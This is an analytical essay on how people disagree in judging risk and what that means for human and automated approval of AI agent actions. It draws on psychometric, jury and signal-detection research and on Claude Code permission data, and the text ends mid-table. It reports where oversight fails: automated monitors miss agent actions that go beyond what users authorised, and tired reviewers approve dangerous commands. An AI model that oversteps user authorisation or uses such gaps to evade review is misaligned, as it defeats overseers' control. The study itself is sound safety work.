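Far more people die in car crashes than from nuclear power, but nuclear power often feels more dangerous. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) studied such judgements by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members also rated each one on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily.

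Researchers call this the psychometric approach. They average everyone's ratings to give each hazard one score per quality, then calculate which qualities rise and fall together across hazards. Risks that people take voluntarily, for instance, also tend to seem well known and controllable. The researchers then use a statistical method called factor analysis to replace each group of related qualities with a single dimension. Finally, they check how well a hazard's position on these dimensions predicts its overall risk rating.

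Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) describes dread and unfamiliarity as two main dimensions of how people perceive risk. Dread is high for risks that seem fatal, catastrophic, involuntary, unfairly distributed or dangerous to future generations. Unfamiliarity is high for risks that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Course notes from Sacramento State's *Honors 101* give nuclear power as an example of high dread and X-rays as an example of low dread. They list genetically engineered food as an unfamiliar risk and bees as a familiar one.

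In the early surveys, three measures predicted the League members' average risk ratings almost perfectly: dread, how likely an accident was to be fatal, and the members' own estimates of deaths. This result applies only to the averages, so it isn't a nearly complete explanation of how individual members perceived risk.

### What averaging hides

In the invented example below, three people rate the risk of four hazards from 0 to 10. Each hazard also has a dread score from 1 to 4.

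| Hazard | Dread | Nadia | Sam | Leo | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| X-rays | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Pesticides | 3 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Nuclear power | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

The average rating rises by exactly one point with each step in dread, so dread explains 100% of the variance in the averages. But it explains only about 19% of the variance in the 12 individual ratings. Nadia's ratings don't correlate with dread at all, and the other two people's ratings correlate with it only weakly. Averaging cancels out the differences between the three people without explaining them.

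Real differences rarely cancel out this completely, but their effect on the average shrinks as the number of people grows. The formula for averaging the psychiatrists' ratings applies here too. If dread explains a fifth of the variance in individual ratings, and everything else varies independently from person to person, then dread explains about 95% of the variance in ratings averaged over 76 people, the number in the 1978 study.

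Sjöberg (2000), a critic of the psychometric model, found in *Factors in Risk Perception* that it explains only around 20% of the variance in raw data, though it explains more when it includes how unnatural a risk seems. Sjöberg later concluded that novelty matters little.

The link between dread and risk is also hard to interpret. Someone who already believes a hazard is very dangerous has good reason to dread it, so dread may result from perceived risk rather than cause it. People may also form one overall impression and use it to answer questions about both dread and risk, as the three psychiatrists may have done with severity and likelihood.

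Many studies that stopped averaging ratings across people also changed the question. The original studies examined differences between hazards, such as why people rate nuclear power as riskier than bicycles. The newer ones often examined differences between people, such as why Sam rates nuclear power as riskier than Nadia does. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, separated the two changes. The model explained less when they used individual ratings, and also when they studied differences between people instead of hazards. The two effects were similar in size.

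Bronfman and colleagues also tried a compromise, using averaged ratings to place all the hazards on one shared set of dimensions and then relating each person's risk judgements to those dimensions. This method can capture cases where two people agree that a technology is unfamiliar but only one finds that worrying.

Researchers usually average risk ratings across people because ordinary factor analysis needs a two-way table, such as hazards by attributes. *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist, Keller and Kiers, 2005) instead used a method that analyses people, hazards and attributes together, which allows for people organising the same hazards differently. The data came from a postal survey in Switzerland about nine attributes of 26 hazards. The differences between people correlated with characteristics such as general trust.

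In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, trust also predicted how much people would delegate to AI. Trust may help explain why users differ about agents, although neither result shows that it causes the difference.

### Experts and the public

The early surveys suggested that people disagree about risk because experts judge the actual danger while the public reacts to dread. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities the researchers measured.

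Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that compared experts with lay people. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in later ones the groups often differed in social and demographic characteristics as well as expertise. For example, if most of the experts are men and most of the lay people are women, a difference between the groups may have little to do with expertise.

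There was especially little evidence on whether experts judge risks more accurately than lay people when *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared insurance underwriters with students. Only one earlier study had checked experts' and lay people's judgements against actual deaths. Its 15 experts, from a mixture of fields, came closer to the true annual figures than the lay people did, but 15 is too few to settle the question. Death rates are also an unusually clear standard, and there is no similar measure of the harm done by an embarrassing email.

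Expertise should help most when people disagree because they assume different facts. An administrator who knows that a company keeps backups can correct a colleague who thinks a deletion is permanent. But technical knowledge wouldn't settle whether an employee's privacy matters more than the team's planning.

Sjöberg finds that experts judge risks much as the public does, except for risks they manage themselves. This exception could matter for AI agents because the staff who know most about an agent's permissions and backups are often responsible for managing its risks. No one has tested whether this responsibility leads them to rate the agent's actions differently from other people.

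### Sex, race, worldview and benefit

Finucane, Slovic and colleagues reported in *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000) that white men in the United States tended to rate hazards as less risky than white women and people of other races did. Sex alone can't explain this, because men of other races also tended to see more risk than white men did.

Such group differences do little to predict what an individual will think. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) concludes that the psychometric model may explain differences between people as well as between hazards. However, it finds that social and demographic characteristics explain little on their own, even though their effects are statistically significant.

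Another explanation, Cultural Theory, is that people worry about risks that threaten the kind of society they prefer. For instance, someone who values equality might worry about powerful companies, while someone who values individual freedom might worry more about regulation. *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) questions whether the theory explains much of the variation in how people perceive risk.

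People also tend to judge risk as low when they think the benefit is high. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues found in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000) that telling people about a technology's benefits could change how risky they thought it was, even though the information contained nothing about risk. The original League survey found little systematic relationship between the risks and benefits of its 30 items, so the tendency doesn't appear in every comparison. If the tendency applies to agents, a user who finds an assistant very helpful might rate its mistakes as less serious than someone who rarely uses it would.

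### Agreement on outrage but not on dollars

In a study of punitive damages by Daniel Kahneman, Cass Sunstein and David Schkade, the scale people used to answer caused much of the disagreement. Juries in most US states can award these damages to punish a wrongdoer, in addition to compensating the victim, and critics have compared the amounts to a lottery.

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, for *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997). Each read ten short descriptions of cases in which an injured customer sued a company. The researchers varied the size of the company and, in some cases, how badly it had hurt the customer, which made 28 versions. Participants assumed that the customer had already received $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was from 0 to 6, another rated how severely to punish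 it from 0 to 6, and a third set punitive damages in dollars.

To imitate juries, the researchers drew 12 people's answers at random for each case and took the median. They did this repeatedly for all 28 versions and calculated how strongly one set of jury verdicts correlated with another. They also tried juries of 30.

| Question | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
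| How outrageous was the behaviour? | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| How severely should the company be punished? | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| How much should it pay? | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The simulated juries agreed closely about outrage and punishment, but their dollar awards varied widely. In the case that people most wanted to punish, the median award was $2 million, and awards ranged from about $500,000 to $15 million even excluding the most extreme 5%.

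Sunstein and colleagues explain this by comparing it with experiments on loudness. If listeners can use any number they like, one might call a tone 200 and a louder one 500, while another calls the same tones 10 and 25. They agree that the second tone is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers differ by a factor of 20. Researchers can prevent this by giving everyone a modulus, a standard tone with a fixed number. Jurors have no modulus for dollars. They know what an award of zero means, but they have no standard for judging how severe a punishment $1 million is.

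The researchers tested this explanation by converting punishment ratings into dollars with one formula for everyone, adjusted only for company size. In 25 of the 28 cases, the converted ratings predicted the whole sample's median award better than the dollar juries did. The dollar juries' error was typically more than twice as large.

The wording of the question also mattered. A worse injury didn't make people rate the company's behaviour as more outrageous, but it slightly raised punishment ratings and increased the average award from about $728,000 to $1.17 million. Similarly, people asked how "bad" an agent's mistake would be might rate how careless the action is or how much damage it would do.

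Women gave higher ratings than men, by about half a point for outrage and 0.37 of a point for punishment. But the average punishment ratings of men and women correlated at 0.974 across the cases, so the two groups ranked the cases in almost the same order. The difference between the groups was almost entirely level noise, meaning a difference in how high their ratings were on average, though individuals within each group still varied considerably.

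The participants read brief summaries, heard no lawyers and didn't discuss the cases. All the cases involved injured customers, and Sunstein and colleagues note that groups might differ more about civil rights or environmental harm. Exxon, which was then contesting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for the study but had no responsibility for its conclusions.

Discussion can make a jury's judgment more extreme than its members' individual views. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people judged cases alone and then in groups of six. Groups that began with low punishment ratings became more lenient, and those that began with high ratings became more severe. In 27% of cases, the group's dollar award matched or exceeded the highest amount any member had chosen beforehand. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's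 review of the wider research, notes that deliberation also made awards more variable. A company that asks a committee to rate agent actions could get more extreme ratings than most of its members would have given alone.

### How far people agree on order

The punitive damages study suggests that people may agree on which agent actions are worse and differ only on how bad an action must be to count as high stakes. If so, adjusting each person's approval threshold would solve most of the problem.

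The evidence for this is weaker than the jury correlations suggest, because each verdict combines 12 people's answers, which hides differences between individuals, as it does in the psychometric model. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), the technical account of the study, allows a comparison at the individual level. The table shows how much of the variance in people's answers comes from differences between the cases. The last column uses only how each person ranked their cases.

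| Question | Original answers | Each person's order |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment | 49% | 58% |
| Dollars | 6% | 51% |

Comparing only the order of people's ratings removes differences in how strict they are and how they use the numbers. For dollars, this raises the share from 6% to 51%, which means much of the disagreement came from how people used the scale.

Using only the order of people's ratings makes much less difference on the scales from 0 to 6, which are more like the severity scales used for agent actions. Differences between cases leave 71% of the variance in outrage ratings unexplained, and using only the order reduces this by 13 percentage points. For punishment ratings, the unexplained share falls from 51% to 42%. Both reductions are less than a fifth of the unexplained variance. This comparison is rough because ratings and ranks have different units,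 but it suggests that most of the variation isn't caused by people using the numbers differently.

The rest could be disagreement about the order or occasion noise, which the study can't separate because nobody rated the same case twice.

The choice of cases probably helped people agree on the order too. Average punishment ratings ranged from about 0.5 to 5.1, so many of the comparisons paired a trivial case with a serious one. Half of the 28 versions had averages between about 4.2 and 5.1, and people may have agreed much less about their order.

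People also agree only modestly on how to rank cases, in the few studies that have measured this for agents. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, students' rankings of when an agent should ask first were only moderately similar. Having people compare two cases instead of grading each one removes most differences in how they use a scale, but it raised agreement only slightly among Shimizu and colleagues' annotators. Adjusting thresholds would therefore help with some disagreements, but probably not most.

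People may also find it harder to use a scale when they see only one action. Everyone in the punitive damages study judged one case before seeing the others, and these first ratings tended to be closer to the middle. Users usually receive approval requests one at a time, so they could have the same difficulty. A few example actions with fixed ratings might give Ines and Omar a common reference for the printer paper. But they couldn't learn from the examples who is on the mailing list, or how much their colleague's privacy should count.

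### Hazards and single agent actions

In psychometric studies, people usually rate broad categories of hazard, such as pesticides or nuclear power. An agent action is a single event that often affects only a few people and is rarely deadly. Factor analysis can only find dimensions on which the chosen items differ. Fatality and catastrophe are a large part of dread, but they would hardly vary across a list of calendar changes, purchases and deleted files. Other qualities might matter more, such as whether the user can see, control or undo the effects.

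The psychometric model may not transfer well even to ordinary computing. Sjöberg argues in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) that the model only partly explains how people perceive and accept risk. One factor he considers missing is whether a technology seems to tamper with nature, which is hard to apply to a refund or a deleted spreadsheet.

The user studies described earlier mostly measured what people would permit or delegate, not how risky they thought those actions were. None had participants rate the same actions for both overall risk and qualities such as control, delay and familiarity. It therefore remains untested whether those qualities explain why a deletion alarms one user but not another.

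## What does disagreement do to oversight that stops only for high-stakes actions?

If an agent stops for approval when an action is rated 7 or higher, it would stop under one person's rating of 7 but not under another's rating of 6. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 agent systems in use and found that 15 ask people to approve actions while the agent works. Disagreement about stakes affects which actions those people are asked to approve and can also affect how carefully they read the requests.

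### When asking is worth the cost

An agent should ask before acting when

p × L > k

Here p is the probability that the action is unwanted, L is the harm it would do if unwanted, and k is the cost of asking, such as the user's time. Suppose a bookkeeping agent is about to pay a supplier $300, and there is a 2% chance that it's the wrong supplier. The expected loss, pL, is $6, so the agent should ask if an interruption costs the user $2. But if the user could get the money back with $20 worth of phone calls, the expected loss is only 40 cents, and the agent should pay without asking.

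Two colleagues who agree on the 2% could therefore still want different things from the agent because only one of them expects a refund. They could also agree on the harm but disagree about p, perhaps because one has seen the agent mix up suppliers before, or about k, perhaps because one is in meetings all day.

A severity threshold uses only L. It matches the full rule only if p and k are about the same for every action, which is unlikely. An agent that follows an explicit instruction to delete a folder is less likely to be making a mistake than one that guesses which folder the user meant, but both deletions would have the same severity rating.

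Researchers have extended the rule in several ways. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts separate losses for interrupting someone, asking a question, acting wrongly and exposing private information. It forbids an agent to act on outside systems when authorisation is unknown, however large the expected benefit, but lets the agent ask for permission. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a limit on the probability of a large loss, so an agent may have to hold back from an action with a low average loss because it has a small chance of causing a very large one.

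### Ratings near the threshold

An invented example shows how disagreement between raters affects a threshold of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose raters differ in general strictness with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their views of a particular action vary with a standard deviation of another 1 point. If these two sources of variation are independent and normally distributed, ratings of one action have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points.

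| Action's average rating | Raters who would stop it | Chance two raters differ | Chance two raters differ after correcting for strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 6.5 | 36% | 46% | 43% |
| 9 | 92% | 14% | 4% |

Raters almost always let the mildest action run, but they split almost evenly on whether to stop the middle one. A rater one point stricter than average would stop the middle action 69% of the time, while a rater one point more lenient than average would stop it 7% of the time.

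Adjusting each person's threshold for their strictness (last column) would remove most of the disagreement about the most serious action, but hardly any about the middle one. When an action is close to the threshold, even small differences in how people see that particular action can change the decision.

As with Mia and Tom's labels, high overall agreement can hide these differences. Suppose that of 1,000 actions, 950 have an average rating of 3, 40 an average of 6.5 and 10 an average of 9. Two raters would agree on whether to stop an action about 98% of the time, but they would agree on only 36% of the actions that at least one of them would stop.

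Lowering the threshold to 6 would catch more of the serious actions. A typical rater would then let through about one in 59 of the actions rated 9 on average, compared with one in 13 at a threshold of 7. But approval requests would nearly double, from about 26 to 51 per 1,000 actions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of a burden each request is and how carefully people read them.

### Ability and willingness to stop

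A reviewer might approve a dangerous action because they can't tell that it's dangerous, or because they need stronger evidence before they are willing to stop anything. Signal detection theory measures these separately. It uses the hit rate H, which is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of safe actions they stop. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets them out, the formulas are

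d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is higher when the reviewer is better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. The criterion, c, is lower when the reviewer is more willing to stop an action.

Three invented reviewers illustrate the difference.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions stopped | d′ | c | Correct decisions if 1% of actions are dangerous |
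|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Karim | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 | 69% |
| Joan | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 69% |

Karim and Joan make the same share of correct decisions, but for different reasons. Karim recognises danger as well as Ruth does but is more ready to stop an action. Joan is worse at recognising danger, so she needs better information or training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that review recommendations, warns that a single accuracy score can't distinguish these two cases. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same argument about people who use AI advice.

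Honest disagreement about harm changes the criterion. If correct decisions have no separate value of their own, the best policy is to stop an action when the evidence is at least β times as likely for a dangerous action as for a safe one, where

β = (share of safe actions ÷ share of dangerous actions) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose one action in 100 is dangerous. Two reviewers both have a sensitivity of 2, but one thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 500 times as bad. Given those beliefs, neither makes a mistake by following the formula, but the first will stop 74% of dangerous actions and 9% of safe ones, while the second will stop 96% of dangerous actions and 42% of safe ones.

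However, someone has to decide which actions are dangerous before anyone can calculate d′. If a reviewer ranks the actions differently from the person who wrote the labels, the disagreement looks like poor sensitivity. Carla, who knew the folder had a backup, would seem bad at detecting danger if Ana's ratings were the standard.

### Approvals in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They don't approve everything, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they think it is dangerous.

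Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

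Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The following table, based on Anthropic's figures, shows how the two overlap.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a tester and the check to approve each command would have caught only six more commands than the check alone. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant approval requests, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands.

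The testers also got worse at refusing dangerous commands during a session. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The check's block rate didn't change with session length.

The check is a language model that reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project don't need the model's approval. For most other actions, the model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to start approving actions.

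Adding the careful stage reduced false alarms but let through more dangerous actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the share of harmless actions blocked fell from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a check with these error rates would still block nearly five harmless actions for every dangerous one it blocked.

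In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. A more accurate severity rating wouldn't have prevented these authorisation errors.

### Inattention and disagreement about stakes

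The experiment didn't ask the testers how serious they thought the command was, so the 13.6% figure doesn't show that people fail to recognise high-stakes actions. Some testers may have approved the command without reading it. Others may have read it and judged, correctly, that nothing valuable was at risk in a test environment. They weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful with files they needed. But people who know they are being evaluated might also pay more attention than they do at work.

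The fall from 17% to 5% is better evidence of inattention, since a command doesn't become less dangerous after 50 harmless prompts. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, testers who had reached their fiftieth prompt could have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness.

The results also don't establish whether the testers became less able to recognise danger or just less willing to refuse, because Anthropic reports only how often they refused the dangerous commands. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, as Claude Code users do, their sensitivity would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2. But if that rate fell from 3% to 0.5%, their sensitivity would have stayed at about 0.9 and only their criterion would have changed. Clearer prompts might help in the first case, while fewer prompts might be enough in the second.

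Inattention and disagreement about stakes can also reinforce each other. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely software practitioners monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, as well as on trust, time and fatigue. Someone who thinks a project has low stakes may therefore skim its approval requests and miss the rare one they would have considered serious.

A follow-up study could show the same testers the command again, without time pressure, and ask how bad running it by mistake would be. A tester who approved the command but later rates the mistake 9 was probably not paying attention. One who rates it 3 probably disagrees with Anthropic about the stakes, or thinks the test environment makes the command harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests also tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, since those who stop asking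 have probably stopped reviewing.

### Severity in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade them. One scale measured severity from 0 to 10, with examples for three of the scores:

- **0:** a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file
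- **7:** damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database
- **10:** irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code

A separate scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those where users approved actions themselves contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review.

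Fixed examples like these give everyone the same reference points, which the jurors in Sunstein and colleagues' study lacked when they set damages in dollars. The difference between the two kinds of session also held at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on exactly where the grader draws the line at 7.

But Anthropic doesn't report how closely the grades match people's ratings. The scale also combines how far the damage spreads with whether anyone can undo it, so an irreversible mistake on one person's computer has no obvious place on it. And users chose which mode to use. If people tend to approve actions themselves when doing riskier work, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed actions as well as the check does.

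On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The data above come only from Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check works in other apps, where an agent may be more likely to send a message or change a calendar than to delete rows from a database. Yan's study of permission requests and user-written rules found that people disagree a good deal about such actions, so it may be harder to say which blocks are correct.

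Users can still override the default. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. By default, no mode automatically approves commands that the software detects as deleting critical folders. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this relies on each user to recognise which changes are high stakes.

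### A model of a tiring reviewer

More approval requests can make a system less safe if they tire the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many difficult cases. Fixed rules and a language model together score each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the others go to a reviewer.

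The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first but becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th review and is only 20% from the 65th onwards.

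The safest setting is between sending the reviewer too few actions, which lets dangerous ones run without review, and sending too many, which tires the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that run at that setting | Dangerous actions that run if everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
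| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan didn't measure the fatigue curve in real people, so these percentages follow from the assumptions. Anthropic's results suggest the assumptions are too optimistic. Its testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, less than the 20% that Turan's most exhausted reviewer catches. In the ask-or-act rule, the benefit of asking is the expected loss, p × L, multiplied by r, the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake. For the $300 invoice with an expected loss of $6, a reviewer who catches 17% of mistakes would save about $1 on average, less than the $2 cost of the interruption.

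Turan also tries to measure how subjective the labels are. Three simulated reviewers labelled the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or blocked. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, but this doesn't measure how much people agree, because the reviewers were language models instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so they disagreed on at least 42. Much of this difference probably comes from the instructions.

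The simulation of fatigue doesn't include this disagreement. It treats one person's labels as correct, and the reviewer misses dangerous actions only because of tiredness. Even a rested reviewer would approve an action they considered acceptable, so disagreement would lower r from the first review, and rest or fewer requests wouldn't fix that.

Turan also chose the penalty for each type of mistake. Running an action that should be blocked carries 50 times the penalty of sending a safe one for review. If an action is either safe or should be blocked, the system should send it for review whenever there is more than about a 2% chance that it should be blocked. With these penalties, and ignoring fatigue, the policy with the lowest overall penalty sent almost everything to the reviewer. Someone who thought the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 would choose a higher threshold, even if they agreed with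 every label.

### Showing reviewers the consequences

People may approve a harmful action because the approval request doesn't show what the action will do. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which contains individual invoice rows. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can't tell from the request that sending the file breaks the user's instruction.

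Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information helps in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They split 80 volunteers evenly among four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The table adds rough estimates of d′ and c, calculated from the pooled decisions.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
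|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Details, user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Reviewers with more information approved fewer unsafe requests, both because they were better at telling them from legitimate ones and because they were more willing to refuse. Reviewers using the short description stopped 45% of unsafe requests, while those who saw the consequence stopped 76%. If the first group had been as willing to refuse as the second, but no better at telling requests apart, they would have stopped about 67%. Greater willingness to refuse therefore explains roughly 70% of the improvement.

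Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, not from stating the consequence. When Hossain and colleagues compared the two screens with identical facts, the consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the statement could have had no effect. Legitimate approvals also fell slightly across the four screens, which is a drawback because reviewers could avoid all unsafe approvals simply by refusing every request.

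More information didn't clearly make reviewers agree more. Based on the pooled approval rates, the chance that two decisions about unsafe requests would differ fell from about 50% with the short description to 37% with the consequence statement. For legitimate requests, it rose from about 15% to 24%. Averaged over both kinds, it was 32% with the short description and 31% with the consequence statement. These figures include differences between requests, so they overstate how often two people would disagree about the same request.

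The experiment tested whether reviewers could recognise a broken instruction, which has a correct answer once they know the facts, but not whether they agreed about how much harm the action would do. Telling reviewers that the file contains individual invoice rows can correct a false belief about its contents, but they could still disagree about whether sending those rows to an auditor is serious. Unsafe requests made up half the total in this experiment and are much rarer in ordinary use, so people may read the same screen less carefully at work.

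### Benchmarks with disputed labels

Benchmarks that test whether an agent stops at the right moment need someone to decide when it should stop. If people disagree, an agent can lose points for a reasonable decision. In the threshold example, an agent that follows the average rating would let the action rated 6.5 run. But if the benchmark used one randomly chosen rater's decision as the correct answer, it would mark the agent wrong 36% of the time. Using the majority decision of three raters would only reduce this to 30%.

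If many of a benchmark's actions are borderline, disagreement between raters limits how high a meaningful score can be. Suppose the average rating is 6.5 for half the actions, 3 for a quarter and 9 for the other quarter. An agent that followed the average ratings perfectly would score about 80% against one rater's labels, or about 85% against the majority label of three raters.

In Pochampally's benchmark of when agents should ask, the three annotators were unanimous on 79 of the 156 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and had no majority on seven. Each annotator agreed with the other two on 73.8% to 79.8% of scenarios, and the best of the ten models matched the majority on 73.4%. A model that scored 90% would have matched the majority more often than the annotators matched each other, but that wouldn't necessarily make it better at deciding when to ask.

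The choice of annotator changed individual scores a lot, by up to 25.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking of the models changed much less, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is good enough to deploy.

However, even comparisons between models can depend on how strict the annotators are. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted on 20.2% of scenarios where the annotators would have intervened, and held back on 29.0% of those where they would have acted. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 25.3% and 23.5%. Both models have a sensitivity of about 1.39, so they differ almost entirely in how willing they are to stop. Flash-Lite stops more readily, so it might do better than 3.6 Flash if the annotators were stricter, and worse if they were more lenient.

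Disputed labels can also penalise a model for respecting the limits of a task. In 12 of Pochampally's matched pairs, one version of the instruction asked for an action and the other asked for something narrower. Without the explicit request, the rate at which models acted fell by between 78 and 100 percentage points. The annotators' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in eight of the 12 pairs, most annotators still thought the agent should act. A model that stopped in those eight cases would be marked as too cautious, although a user who dislikes overreach might prefer that it stop.

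A poor method can also get a high score. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for words associated with risk or missing information. It matched the annotators 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 matched pairs.

Some researchers avoid disputes by building the correct answer into the task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, only one of which contains a reason not to act. An agent gets credit only if it stops in that task and acts in the other, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. One of the eight categories covers high-stakes actions, and no model scored above 53.3% on it.

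Three annotators each checked 100 of these pairs and considered 94% to 98% of them well designed. These figures don't show that people would agree about when the agent should stop, because accepting that a task is well designed is easier than choosing the same answer without seeing it. Scoring in pairs also increases the effect of any remaining disputes on the score. If 10% of the labels were wrong, independently of one another, an agent that made every decision correctly would score 81%.

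Removing disputed cases makes scores easier to interpret, but it also removes the decisions where an approval threshold matters most. Pochampally kept them and also compared how often a model chose each response with the share of annotators who chose it. If one annotator in three would ask first, a model that sometimes asks is closer to the annotators' views than one that never does. This measure doesn't determine what the agent should do in a particular case, where it must either act or ask.

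When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that determined the correct decision, they applied it with 97.3% to 100% accuracy. Their much lower scores on the main benchmark therefore come mostly from situations where they weren't told which rule to follow and the annotators often disagreed about the rule.

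## How can a model learn from raters who disagree?

Suppose an agent proposes to send a client the mobile numbers of everyone on a project team. Five people rate the severity of this action 2 out of 10, and five rate it 8. The average is 5, a rating that nobody gave. If the agent asks for approval only when a model predicts a severity of 6 or more, and the model has learned the average, the agent will send the numbers without asking, even though half the raters scored the action above that threshold.

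Researchers have developed several ways to learn from ratings like these. The table shows what each would produce for the ten ratings above.

| Method | What it learns from | Output for this action | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Each rater's decision to stop or allow | A tie | The larger group is right |
| Averaging | The ratings | 5, so the action runs | Errors cancel out, and every step on the scale is equally large |
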